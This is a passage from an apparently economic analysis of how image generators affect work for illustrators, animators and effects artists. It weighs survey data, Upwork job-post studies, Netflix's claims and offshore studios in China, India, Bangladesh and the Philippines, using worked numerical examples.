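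Six months is too short to support much of that conclusion, because hiring varies with the season. Employers also advertise to replace people who leave, so more advertisements don't necessarily mean more jobs. Adobe has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI tools and also sells software subscriptions to the people those tools might replace.

Even among people still in work, AI users' positive experiences may have little to do with AI. A summary from the Association for Cultural Economics International reports that frequent users had higher job satisfaction and more burnout. This link weakened considerably once the analysis controlled for stable differences between individuals, possibly because people in demanding, interesting jobs use AI more.

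### From lost commissions to lost jobs

Headlines often describe lost commissions as lost jobs, although an illustrator who loses one of 20 clients still has work. In 2024 The Bookseller reported on a survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union, in which a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI. The games and animation site 80 Level covered the same survey under the headline claim that a quarter of illustrators had "lost their jobs".

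The same percentage of illustrators reporting lost work can reflect very different losses across the trade. Take 100 illustrators with 20 commissions each, or 2,000 in total. If 46 of them lose one commission each, the total falls by 2.3 per cent, and probably everyone stays in work. If the same 46 lose ten each, the total falls by 23 per cent, and some will have to leave the trade. In both cases, a survey would find that 46 per cent had lost work. Neither total includes commissions that new clients might place because pictures have become cheaper.

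Trade surveys mostly reach people already in the profession, so their income questions miss former illustrators and graduates who never got started. They also reach few people in lower-wage countries. Only seven of the artists who told Jiang and colleagues where they lived were in South East Asia, so their survey provides almost no evidence about the studios there that work for foreign clients.

The cause of a loss is also often unclear. In Communicate magazine's *Creative freelancers report rising stress as AI anxiety and budget cuts bite*, half of 152 self-employed respondents named client budget cuts as the biggest harm to their work in 2025. One contributor to Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* remembers commissioning covers for about £450 fifteen years ago and now receives offers of £350. Another illustrator describes agencies losing contracts and publications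 closing. Image generators can't have caused the stagnation in fees before 2022.

Budget cuts and AI can also both contribute to the loss of a single commission. If a magazine halves its art budget and generates the pictures it can no longer afford, the illustrator will reasonably report that AI took her work. But without the generator, the editor might have licensed a stock photograph or printed the article without a picture. To find out whether AI reduced the total amount of paid illustration work, a researcher would have to ask what the editor would otherwise have bought, which the illustrator usually can't know.

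## Evidence on the size and content of projects

Clients are more likely than illustrators to know what they would have bought without an image generator. Netflix said in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI. On Upwork, Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher in AI-related job posts than in other posts from the same category and month. Both findings fit the idea that saved time goes into more ambitious work. But the Upwork figure compares different projects, not the same project before and after AI, and neither source gives artists' total paid hours.

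### How Upwork posts are classed as AI-related

The Upwork study has six authors, three who work for Upwork and three for OpenAI. They used a language model to read each post, including its title, description, requested skills and category. A post counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools, or wants someone to improve something AI produced.

The label therefore describes what the client asked for, which may differ from how the freelancer works. An ordinary illustration commission counts as non-AI work even if the illustrator uses Midjourney without telling the client. In Envato's survey, more than half of creatives did not tell clients about their AI use. Connecting a chatbot to an online shop, however, counts as AI-related work. Building chatbots and machine-learning models was the most common task in AI-related posts in 2025, with 17.8 per cent of all task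 mentions, so the main results cover freelance work in general, and image work is only part of that.

The researchers measured what each project contained by sorting more than 3,000 descriptions of activities into over 400 standard tasks, such as "create and produce videos", and then counting the different tasks in each post.

### Slightly more tasks, in less familiar combinations

AI-related posts contained 3.35 tasks on average and other posts 3.19, a difference of 5 per cent. AI-related posts were more likely to contain three or four tasks and less likely to contain one or two, but no more likely to contain five or more. The comparison does not adjust for the category of work, so the difference could arise because AI is more common in fields where projects have several parts.

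Overlapping task definitions could also produce a gap this small. A post asking for one video can count under both "create and produce videos" and "create and edit AI-generated video". If about one in six AI-related posts gained an extra task this way, that would account for the whole difference.

A bigger drawback for illustration work is that the count ignores quantity. It counts a task once even if the post repeats it, so an order for ten drawings has the same number of tasks as an order for a hundred. The count would not change if image generators led clients to order more pictures of the same kind, which is the main way projects would grow under the theory.

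The combinations of tasks differed more clearly. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks uncommon if fewer than 200 posts had requested both before the generative AI era. Such pairs made up 8.4 per cent of the pairs in an average AI-related post and 2.4 per cent in other posts. Their appendix separates the pairs in AI-related posts by whether the tasks themselves involve AI:

| Pair of tasks | Share of all pairs | Share that was uncommon before |
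|---|---|---|
| Neither task involves AI | 60% | 3.4% |
| One task involves AI | 33% | 12.1% |
| Both tasks involve AI | 7% | 15.7% |

Most of the difference between AI and non-AI posts comes from pairs that include an AI task. Among pairs of ordinary tasks, 3.4 per cent are uncommon in AI posts, not far above the 2.4 per cent in non-AI posts, though the two figures use different weights. In nearly all the uncommon pairs, both tasks had appeared in at least 200 earlier posts, but that threshold is low. A task with only 300 earlier posts is unlikely to have appeared with any particular other task in 200 of them. Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to be recombined.

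A more detailed comparison of 104,030 posts adjusts for the number of tasks, the category and the month. Pairs of tasks in posts for generative AI and creative production had been about 60 per cent rarer in earlier posts than pairs from comparable non-AI posts. If a typical non-AI pair had appeared in 1 per cent of earlier posts, a typical creative AI pair had appeared in about 0.4 per cent. Clients who want AI video, for example, may ask for editing and motion graphics in the same post. This is good evidence that the content of these projects is unusual, but an unusual project can be small. A logo with a five-second animated version is a less familiar order than a forty-page picture book but takes far less work.

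AI-related work as a whole has also become more varied. Chin and colleagues measured this with the "effective number" of tasks, which is one divided by the sum of the tasks' squared shares and equals ten when ten tasks are equally common. This number rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. It pools all AI-related posts, so it can rise even if every project stays the same size, for example when some clients order chatbots and others begin to order videos.

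### Larger budgets and longer contracts

Budgets provide the best evidence in the study that AI-related projects are larger. Before adjustment, fixed-price budgets were about 70 per cent higher in AI-related posts than in other posts, and posted hourly rates were 9 per cent higher. Within the same category and month, the budget gap was 52 per cent, but the gap in hourly rates shrank to 1.5 per cent. Among hourly posts that led to a hire, freelancers worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days on AI-related projects than on others.

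If clients with fixed budgets pay hourly rates similar to those in the hourly contracts, a 52 per cent higher budget and a 1.5 per cent higher rate imply about 50 per cent more hours, close to the 41 per cent in the hourly contracts. AI-related projects therefore seem to contain more paid work, rather than the same work at a higher price.

Higher average budgets for AI-related projects don't show that AI made projects larger. Suppose a site has 60 small projects at $500 and 40 large ones at $1,000. Clients then request AI tools for 30 of the large projects and 10 of the small ones, perhaps because bigger companies adopt new software sooner. The average budget is now $875 for AI-related projects and $583 for the others, a gap of 50 per cent, although no project has changed size. Comparing posts within a category does not remove this problem, because "Art & Illustration" can include both a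 single avatar and a complete picture book.

Displacement could produce the same gap. If clients make simple AI pictures themselves and post only the jobs they can't manage, the AI-related posts will be large because the small ones no longer appear.

Contracts can also get longer while the total amount of paid work falls. A client who used to hire an illustrator and an animator for ten hours each might now hire one person with AI tools for fourteen. The contract would be 40 per cent longer, but paid hours would have fallen from 20 to 14 and one freelancer would have lost the client. This is a realistic possibility, since Chin and colleagues note that clients may now seek combinations of tasks that used to belong to different specialists. To rule it out, researchers would need to add up each client's contracts before and after the client began to use AI.

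Chin and colleagues call the budget comparison descriptive and make no causal claim for it, although their conclusion suggests that AI may encourage clients to take on more ambitious projects. Both companies benefit from that interpretation, because OpenAI sells the tools and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. In a press release for its Future Workforce Index, Upwork (2026) also published a more flattering figure, reporting that freelancers doing AI work earn 34 per cent more per hour. That figure measures earnings rather than posted rates, but the contrast with 1.5 per cent shows that the result depends heavily on whether the comparison is between similar kinds of work.

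### Illustration lost share while video gained

The study also tracks how posts were divided among categories of work. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, illustration and graphic design each lost 0.14 percentage points, and video and animation gained 1.38. The same loss in points is much more serious for illustration, which is a far smaller category:

| Category | Share of posts, early 2025 | Early 2026 | Relative change in share | Change in total posts that would leave the category's posts level |
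|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% | +13% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% | +1% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% − 1.38 = 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | −14% |

The last column is included because the number of posts can't be worked out from shares alone. If the total number of posts had grown by 13 per cent over the year, clients would have posted as many illustration jobs as before. If it had fallen by 14 per cent, they would have posted no more video jobs than before, even though video's share rose.

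Chin and colleagues don't publish the total number of Upwork posts, but they report that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so the total was falling too. If it has kept falling since then, illustrators have lost more than 11 per cent of their posts in the past year.

Art and illustration accounted for 5.9 per cent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, over five times its share of Upwork posts. Graphic design accounted for 2.3 per cent, and video and animation for 1.0 per cent. These shares are consistent with people generating single pictures themselves but still hiring someone for finished layouts and films. However, the conversations include personal ones, and someone who makes a birthday card with ChatGPT would probably never have hired an illustrator. Across all 63 categories, ChatGPT use was only loosely related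 to changes in the share of Upwork posts. In 43 categories, the share fell where ChatGPT use was relatively high or rose where it was low, while the other 20 did not fit this pattern.

Projects can also expand to include tasks from other jobs. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8 per cent of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. Designers were among the workers more likely to take on a variety of such tasks. When a designer also writes the advertising copy, the copywriter may have less work.

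### Shots that Netflix says it could not have afforded

Company accounts, unlike the job posts, include statements about what would have happened without AI. The best-known example is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series that Netflix released in April 2025. Its creators wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ2 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2025), co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that AI tools completed the sequence ten times faster than traditional methods could have, and that the usual cost "just wouldn't have been feasible for a show on that budget". Film Stories puts the budget at $15 million.

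If Sarandos is right, the project grew and no effects artist lost work on that sequence. Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows* instead describes Netflix as using AI rather than contracting an effects studio. The two accounts differ over what the production would have done without AI. It might have dropped the scene or paid a local studio for a simpler one. People did work on the AI version, including a team from Eyeline, an innovation group inside Netflix's own effects company, so the sequence may have created some work there even if an outside studio lost a contract.

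Sarandos gave no figures for the hours or the cost, and he compared the speed with that of a version nobody made. He was answering a financial analyst's question about the company's AI plans. His account may still be accurate, but it is a single executive's estimate.

A year later Netflix reported much wider use, telling shareholders that its creative partners had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in 2026, mostly in post-production (the work that follows filming). It named three live-action productions in which AI helped to make larger crowds, historical battles and opening views of a place. One was *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary about the United States. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, reports Sarandos's claim that the documentary's 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage took half the usual time and money to make.

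Netflix was inconsistent about how often productions would have left out key shots without AI. It wrote "in some cases" in its shareholder letter, but Sarandos said "many of the cases" on the call that day (quoted in Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*). In the remaining cases, productions would presumably have made the shots anyway, so AI could have reduced someone's paid work. Larger crowds may also have reduced work for extras, who are not included in counts of effects artists.

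Sarandos also said that the savings "will likely be reinvested into more content". Netflix's spending on content rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. But spending was already growing, by an average of 8 per cent a year over the past five years, and part of the recent increase pays for live programming. The totals cover far more than visual work, so it's unclear from them whether spending on effects or animation has grown.

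Lower prices are not driving the expansion either, since Netflix raised its subscription prices in several countries in the first half of 2026. Viewing hours grew by only 2 per cent. Any additional work for artists therefore depends on whether Netflix spends the saving on more or better productions, perhaps to keep subscribers from leaving. It could also give the money to shareholders, and in the second quarter it bought back $4.7 billion of its own shares.

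A Netflix investment might create jobs in animation. Lang reports that the company was hiring for INKubator, which job listings described as a "GenAI-native animation studio" for shorts and specials. Netflix later called it an artist-led incubator and said that films from its main animation studio would continue to use traditional techniques. INKubator's shorts and specials could be additional work, or they could replace films that another studio would have animated by hand.

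### Cuts at growing companies

In October 2026 Netflix announced that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, or 6 per cent of its staff. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) reports that quarterly profit had risen by 44 per cent on the year before. The evidence doesn't support describing these cuts as AI replacing artists. CBS News' *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows* lists the affected departments as product, technology, legal and human resources, and the passages it quotes from the staff memo don't mention AI.

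Lang (2026) reports in *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs* that the cuts reached animation. Lang names two managers who lost their jobs and says it was unclear whether any production artists had. Many people who work on Netflix productions are employed by outside studios, so Netflix's headcount would not reflect their job losses or gains.

Advertising offers a clearer case of cuts in spending on images. In May 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that image generators had reduced its image production costs by about $6 million a year, although it was running more campaigns. It had used them to make more than 1,000 images in three months, and a new image took seven days instead of six weeks. Klarna had also cut its spending on outside marketing suppliers by a quarter, though these included translators and social media agencies as well as image makers. The company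 was promoting itself as an early adopter of AI, so it had reason to make the savings look large. But if its figures are roughly right, it produced more images while spending less on them, as pessimists predict.

### Computer graphics in film

Optimists often point to film, where faster computers led to more elaborate pictures. Rendering, the calculation that turns three-dimensional models into a finished picture, took Pixar about 800,000 machine hours for the 114,240 frames of *Toy Story* (1995), or about seven hours per frame. A frame of *Monsters University* (2013) took about 29 hours, even though computers were vastly faster by then. The two figures may not count computer time in the same way, but rendering clearly did not become quick. Pixar used the extra power for fur, cloth and more realistic light. People in the field call this pattern, in which rendering time stays about the same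 as computers improve, Blinn's law, after the computer scientist Jim Blinn.

The number of effects shots also grew. *Jurassic Park* (1993) had about 60 shots with computer-generated images, while *Avengers: Endgame* (2019) had about 2,500 effects shots of all kinds, roughly 40 times as many. Total work per film would have stayed level only if human hours per shot had fallen by about 98 per cent. They almost certainly did not fall that far, since *Endgame* needed the staff of several effects companies.

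The growth did not protect everyone. *Jurassic Park* was originally going to use stop-motion puppets for many of its dinosaurs, but computer animation took over much of that work. Effects studios were not secure either. Rhythm & Hues filed for bankruptcy in February 2013, and its work on *Life of Pi* won an Academy Award later that month.

Faster rendering in visual effects is a poor guide to the impact of image generators, mainly because it saved machine time. People still had to build the models, animate them and combine them with the filmed footage for each new shot, so more shots meant more work for artists. An image generator saves artists' time, and a client can sometimes use one to make another picture without hiring anyone.

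Film effects may be somewhere in between for now. Mohsen Mousavi, an executive at Eyeline, said at a conference in Turin that generative models can do 60 to 70 per cent of the job, but that the last 30 per cent is what matters in film, according to *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про. Eyeline uses AI to change locations, crowds, lighting and even the camera position after the actors have finished. Mousavi may have meant the quality of the result rather than working hours. If he meant hours, artists would do 30 to 40 per cent of the old work on each shot, and films would need 2.5 to 3.3 times as many shots to keep the same number of people employed.

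### One documentary, term by term

*The American Experiment* is a good case for the identity from the theory section, because Netflix gave both a quantity and a saving. Minutes of footage can take the place of images:

| Term | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1 series | 1 series |
| Minutes of this kind of footage | 17 | Unknown, perhaps 0 to 17 |
| Share made by hired artists | Unknown | Unknown |
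| Artist hours per minute | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hours per worker | Unknown | Unknown |

The claim that the footage took half the time and half the money does not show how many hours people worked on it. A team can finish in half the time because it has twice as many people. Costs also include software and computing, and Netflix did not say whether "half the cost" includes any of its spending on developing or buying the tools.

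Suppose, though, that hired artists make all the footage and that a conventional minute takes 100 hours of their work. The effect on paid hours then depends on how much footage the series would have had without AI, and on how much time AI really saves:

| Conventional minutes without AI | Artist hours without AI | Change if AI halves hours per minute | Change if AI cuts them by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
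| 0 | 0 | +850 | +170 |
| 5 | 500 | +350 | −330 |
| 10 | 1,000 | −150 | −830 |
| 17 | 1,700 | −850 | −1,530 |

In every row, the finished series has 17 minutes of such footage. If the hours per minute halve, artists gain work as long as the series would have had less than 8.5 minutes without AI. If AI is as fast as Sarandos said it was on *El Eternauta*, and the hours fall in proportion, the limit is 1.7 minutes.

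Even the case in the first row could involve some lost work. A history series that can't afford a battle scene usually shows something else, such as a licensed painting, a map or a drawing made for the programme. If the AI battle scene replaced commissioned drawings, an illustrator lost a fee even though effects artists gained hours of work.

The number of projects could also change if Netflix reinvests the saving as Sarandos expects. Another series with battle scenes would restore some of the lost hours, but a boxing match would restore almost none, even though it also counts as more content.

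## Outsourcing to lower-cost regions

Since long before image generators existed, animation, effects and game companies in rich countries have bought part of their work from studios where wages are lower, and small businesses have hired illustrators abroad through sites such as Upwork. A client who starts using a generator may therefore stop paying an overseas artist rather than a local one. Freelancers and studios in Bangladesh, China and India say prices for their work have been falling. The effect on total employment is much less clear, because many studios also lost work to cuts in American television or to a freeze on Chinese game licences.

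### How the work was already divided

Work on an animated series is easy to divide between companies. The owner usually keeps the writing and main designs, while a studio abroad animates the characters, draws backgrounds or finishes the shots. Philippine studios mostly do this production and post-production work, especially in 2D. Malikhaing Pinoy's *Digital Animation Background Study* (2024) reports that they mainly serve the Western market, followed by Japan and Europe.

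The Philippine animation industry is small, with about $60 million in revenue and more than 7,500 workers in 2024, according to national animation council figures cited in *From talent pool to powerhouse* (Mahino, 2025). That is roughly $8,000 of revenue per worker, about an eighth of an American graphic designer's median wage. The comparison is imprecise because the council may count part-time workers, but it shows why a foreign client would put up with the time difference.

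India's industry is about twenty times as large. Its animation, effects and post-production companies earned 105 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) in 2025, according to AnimationXpress' *FICCI EY Report 2026* (2026), which summarises an annual report by an Indian business federation and the consultancy EY. Effects accounted for 48 billion rupees. The total includes work for Indian films, so it does not measure exports alone.

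Freelancers sell their work abroad without going through a studio. Rest of World's *The Workers at the Frontlines of the AI Revolution* (2023) cites a study of 11 online platforms in which India, Pakistan and Bangladesh were among the largest hubs for freelancers in 2020. Most clients were in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain. One illustrator in Guadalajara, Mexico, said he earned more from foreign start-ups and small businesses than he would from local clients.

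### A domestic artist, an offshore artist or a tool

The following costs are invented. A domestic artist charges $50 an hour and an offshore artist charges $8. The offshore artist takes a little longer, and the client spends $40 on coordination, such as writing a fuller brief and checking the files. The table doesn't include the cost of the tool because it is so small per image.

| Cost of one image | Domestic artist | Offshore artist |
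|---|---|---|
| Without a tool | 6 hours × $50 = $300 | 8 hours × $8 + $40 = $104 |
| With a tool | 1 hour × $50 = $50 | 1.5 hours × $8 + $40 = $52 |

Without a generative image tool, the client saves $196 by hiring abroad. With the tool, an offshore artist costs $2 more than a local one. The difference in hourly wages is the same, but it applies to fewer hours, while the coordination cost doesn't change.

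If the $40 covers a whole batch, the offshore studio is cheaper for any order of two or more images. For 20 images, it charges $280 in total and the domestic artist charges $1,000. A magazine that needs one spot illustration might therefore switch to a domestic artist, while the producer of a series with hundreds of backgrounds would keep buying abroad.

The client can also have an employee generate the images instead of hiring either artist. If the employee costs $40 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each image, the batch of 20 costs $200. If each image takes half an hour, the batch costs $400 and the offshore studio is once again cheaper.

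Depending on these costs, a tool can have three effects on offshore work:

- **Clients replace offshore work first.** Like a spot illustration, this work already comes with a separate written brief. On the other hand, replacing a $104 image saves much less than replacing a $300 one.
- **Work returns home.** Domestic artists with tools finish small jobs in less time than a client needs to brief a studio abroad.
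- **Offshore studios take on larger jobs.** In the example, a batch of 20 images used to cost $1,320. For the same money, a studio with the tool could deliver 106.

An offshore studio can win a contract and still need far fewer artists. If an order of 20 images used to take 160 hours and now takes 30, the client would have to order about 107 images for the artists to work as many hours as before.

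### Bangladeshi freelancers and the adoption bind

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of the eleven who worked in design and media, ten used generative AI and seven said AI was replacing freelance work. Across all fields, most of those who saw people being replaced thought it was happening to others, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or workers in other sectors.

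One former graphic designer said the freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people were now charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. A marketing freelancer said that when she asked clients why they offered less for a design, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." A client who is wrong about this can still get a discount if the freelancer can't afford to lose the order.

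Hasan calls the pattern an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to avoid being one of the people it replaces, but competitors and clients have the same tools, and the market price falls. Some invented figures for a freelancer who sells ten logos a week show how this works:

| | Price per logo | Hours per logo | Earnings per hour | Weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | $5 | 2 | $2.50 | $50 |
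| Only she uses AI | $5 | 0.5 | $10 | $50 |
| Everyone uses AI | $2 | 0.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Everyone except her uses AI | $2 | 2 | $1 | $20 |

She has good reason to adopt AI because it raises her hourly earnings whatever other freelancers do. But once everyone has adopted it and the price has dropped to $2, she earns $30 a week less than before. She would need 25 orders a week to earn $50 again. These would take 12.5 hours instead of 20, so she would be better off if enough new clients wanted cheap logos. Whether freelancers as a group lose income therefore depends on the price elasticity of demand.

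The interviews suggest this mechanism is plausible, but they don't establish how common it is. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, one of them in design and media, and the logo prices come from one person's account. No participant said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Twenty-five of the 30 were students, whom Hasan found through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. More newcomers could also have pushed prices down without AI, which is the explanation the former designer put first.

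Other freelancers have gained clients. Rest of World interviewed a man in Patna, India, who switched from writing game plots to illustrating books with Midjourney in March 2023 and was soon receiving five to seven enquiries every morning. A contractor in Cairo illustrated children's books with image generators and expected AI to create more opportunities while lowering some prices. Both started when few competitors offered the same service.

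### Unpaid hours in Kenya and the price of an image in India

Freelancers also spend many hours on unpaid work, such as writing proposals and updating portfolios. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, built a model that counts this time. The model covers writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development, but not image work. Latif scored each task for how far AI could automate, replace or improve it, and compared the results with a survey of 52 freelancers and 20 interviews in Nairobi.

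In the model, AI greatly changes all four kinds of work but threatens livelihoods less, partly because it saves time on unpaid tasks, which make up about 28 per cent of the work. An illustrator who spends 12 hours a week looking for clients could halve that time and sell the six hours saved, if there is demand for them.

However, if every freelancer uses the saved time to send twice as many proposals, clients receive twice as many bids for the same number of jobs. The freelancers in Nairobi did report growing competition. The model also gives writers the lowest risk of the four groups, even though Hui and colleagues found losses among writers on Upwork. Its scores are more useful for identifying which tasks matter than for predicting who will lose work.

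Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, compared the cost of a generated image with that of a human-made one:

| | Estimated cost in rupees |
|---|---|
| Standard Adobe Firefly image | 0.40–0.50 |
| Standard Midjourney image, fast mode | 3–4 |
| Premium or high-resolution image | up to 8–10 |
| Design by a person, 0.5–1.5 hours | 150–3,000 |

The per-image prices are estimates, because neither company publishes a simple price for one image. Ravindran and colleagues derived them from subscription plans and comparison blogs, converted them from dollars, and describe the result as an order-of-magnitude comparison. The cost of a human designer is just as uncertain, because the job site they used lists 300 to 2,000 rupees an hour on one page and 2,000 to 12,000 for freelancers on another.

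The comparison is also between the cost of one attempt and the cost of a finished design. Suppose a designer who charges 300 rupees an hour spends 15 minutes writing prompts, choosing an image and correcting it. That time costs 75 rupees, many times more than the image itself. The saving over the cheapest human-made design, at 150 rupees, then falls from more than 90 per cent to about half.

Saving 15 minutes of an Indian designer's time is worth less than a dollar, compared with $12.50 for an American designer paid $50 an hour. Low Indian wages therefore weaken the case for automating this work in India, but clients abroad may still generate the images themselves instead of sending the work there.

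### Chinese game illustrators

Some of the earliest accounts of lost work come from China. According to MIT Media Lab's *Is the Panic Over AI Art Overblown*, a freelancer agreed to draw 65 sketches for a company at 120 yuan ($17.70) each. The company liked and paid for the first draft, but days later replaced him with an AI tool that cost 2 cents per image. At those prices, the full set would have cost about $1,150 from the freelancer and $1.30 from the tool, not counting anyone's time.

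In April 2023 Rest of World reported on illustrators in the Chinese game industry. A freelancer who used to earn 3,000 to 7,000 yuan per promotional poster said this work had stopped in February. Companies now offered her a tenth of the old rate to fix lighting or misshapen bodies in AI pictures. At a Chongqing studio that designs for major Chinese game developers, five of the 15 character illustrators had lost their jobs, and a colleague thought AI was part of the reason.

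These studios mostly worked for clients in their own country, so the jobs had not been offshored. But like offshore studios, they depended on contracts that a publisher could cancel.

Prices fell sharply at some contractors. *Game Animators Laid Off as AI Starts to Take Over* (Liu and Liu, 2023) quotes an industry veteran who said that outsourcing companies used to charge at least 8,000 yuan to draw a character, and that AI could cut this to about 2,000. A director at another contractor said that AI did roughly the first half of the artists' work. If both are right, the price fell faster than the hours. For example, if a character used to take 40 hours and now takes 20, revenue per hour fell from at least 200 yuan to about 100.

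The director's company had let about 30 per cent of its staff go in the first three months of 2023. But some artists at game developers told Liu and Liu that the real reason for the industry's layoffs was the suspension of new game licences the year before. A recruiter estimated that the number of illustrator jobs had dropped by about 70 per cent in a year, and told Rest of World that the causes were regulation, a slow economy and AI. It is impossible to say how much of the drop was due to AI.

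An artist at a leading game company said that employees used to draw one scene or character a day, and that with generative tools they could now make 40 for their bosses to choose from. She and her colleagues worked longer hours because they feared layoffs. Managers would presumably reject most of the 40 pictures, so the increase is poor evidence that the games contained more art.

The loss of contracts continued after 2023. Guo and Wen (2025), in *"Covertly Using" Generative AI in China's Gaming Industry*, interviewed nine people between 2023 and 2025. One, who worked in a small art outsourcing team, said his company had laid off more than half its employees as clients turned to AI, and might go bankrupt. Interviewees at a small studio and a large company also said that game developers were using AI to make simple images they used to outsource. Makers of simple browser games had gone furthest,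 replacing mass outsourcing with their own AI projects.

Companies were careful about using generated pictures for characters, because players buy new costumes for them and inspect the costumes for signs of AI. The companies used AI much more freely for backgrounds, which players don't buy. Contractors who specialise in characters may therefore keep more of their work than those who draw scenery, as long as players continue to object.

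One of Guo and Wen's interviewees said that companies would never give AI as a reason for dismissing people, because everyone uses it secretly. Official reasons for layoffs in China may therefore understate the role of AI. Nine interviews can't show how often this happens, and only one interviewee represented an outsourcing firm.

An art director quoted in *AI Transforms Video Game Development in China, Slashing Production Times* (Zheng, 2025) said that artists used to want AI only to help with drawing, but that some start-ups were now exploring agents that take on more complex work. If such agents become reliable, game companies could stop outsourcing whole packages of art and animation, even though larger orders currently give contractors an advantage.

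### Animation and effects in India and the Philippines

AnimationXpress' *Indian VFX industry in 2025* reports that India's combined revenue from animation, effects and post-production fell by 9 per cent in 2024, to 103 billion rupees, and that revenue from effects alone fell by 14 per cent. Combined revenue grew by 1.6 per cent in 2025, but was still about 7 per cent below the 113 billion rupees predicted in a forecast published by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

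Most explanations have little to do with AI. EY (2025) cited a global decline in the animation and effects work outsourced to India. AnimationXpress mentioned struggling international studios, and its *FICCI EY Report 2025* (2025) listed the Hollywood writers' strike, rising production costs and the rise of AI.

AnimationXpress reports that Indian animation revenue fell by 6 per cent in 2025, while American orders fell by 11 per cent. Netflix and Apple TV+ together ordered 15 animated series in 2022 and five in 2025. Work that Indian studios lost because a series was never made was not lost to image generators, but AI could still have reduced the work on the series that went ahead.

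Effects studios delivered more work without earning much more. In EY's *Stories, scale and impact* (2026), the head of one Indian studio describes "only higher volumes delivered at lower price points". According to AnimationXpress's summary of the report, studios used AI to offset lower prices, saving up to 40 per cent of the time on tasks such as clean-up and rotoscoping. Rotoscoping is tracing around an actor or object frame by frame so that artists can place it against a different background.

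Whether this reduces employment depends on how much time is saved on each shot as a whole. Suppose a studio delivers 25 per cent more shots at prices 20 per cent lower, so its revenue stays the same. If each shot takes 40 per cent less time, total hours fall by 25 per cent. If savings on rotoscoping and clean-up cut the total time per shot by only 10 per cent, total hours rise by 12.5 per cent.

Indian films offer some evidence of larger projects. Domestic producers used more visual effects in 2025, and spending on effects and post-production rose to between 10 and 15 per cent of the budgets of mid-budget films. Optimists would expect this increase if lower prices attracted clients who previously went without effects, but a growing taste for spectacle could also explain it. The summary does not include how many more artists worked on these films.

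Headcount changed for reasons that revenue doesn't show. Up to 2,000 people in Bengaluru lost their jobs when the effects company Technicolor collapsed in 2025, and the British company Jellyfish Pictures halted operations, affecting more than 100 artists in Mumbai. In the same year, two other foreign effects companies, Scanline and Barnstorm, expanded into Hyderabad. Netflix, which owns Scanline, promotes AI as a way to save money on effects but was still investing in Indian artists.

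The Philippine animation council forecasts that the industry's workforce will double to more than 15,000 by 2028 and that the industry's value will reach $141 million, according to SunStar's *PH animation sector steps up global push* (2025). The council reports stronger demand and wants studios to develop their own characters and stories instead of relying on foreign contracts. It has reason to be optimistic because it represents the industry, so its forecast is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

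Growth in Philippine outsourcing as a whole is also weak evidence about animation work. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the sector, which includes call centres and IT services, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, earned $40 billion and is still expanding. Animation's $60 million would be about 0.15 per cent of that revenue, so the total could keep growing even if every animation studio in the country closed.

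Export totals have the same problem. Indian creative exports of all kinds grew by 20 per cent in 2023 to about $11 billion, according to CII's *India to the World*. That total is about eight times the revenue of the country's animation and effects companies, whose sales fell the following year.

### When offshoring looks like AI, and the reverse

A statistician who counts only the artists in one country can mistake offshoring for AI, or miss the effect of AI altogether. In this invented example, a company starts with ten artists at home and ten abroad:

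| What happens | At home | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The company moves five jobs abroad | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A generator replaces five artists at home | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A generator replaces five artists abroad | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Artists at home use a generator to take over all the work | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If a company moves five jobs abroad in the year it buys an image generator, its domestic payroll shrinks as much as if the generator had replaced five people. If the generator replaces artists abroad instead, the domestic payroll doesn't change, and a researcher might conclude that AI is harmless. If the company then brings the work home, it might add two domestic jobs while its total employment falls by eight.

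AI can also cause offshoring. A virtual assistant in the Philippines told Rest of World that she used ChatGPT to improve her writing for an American client. If translation and writing tools made it easier to brief an illustrator abroad, the coordination cost in the example might fall from $40 to $10. A single offshore image would then cost $22, less than half the domestic price. The domestic artist would lose the job to someone abroad whom the client would not have hired without AI.

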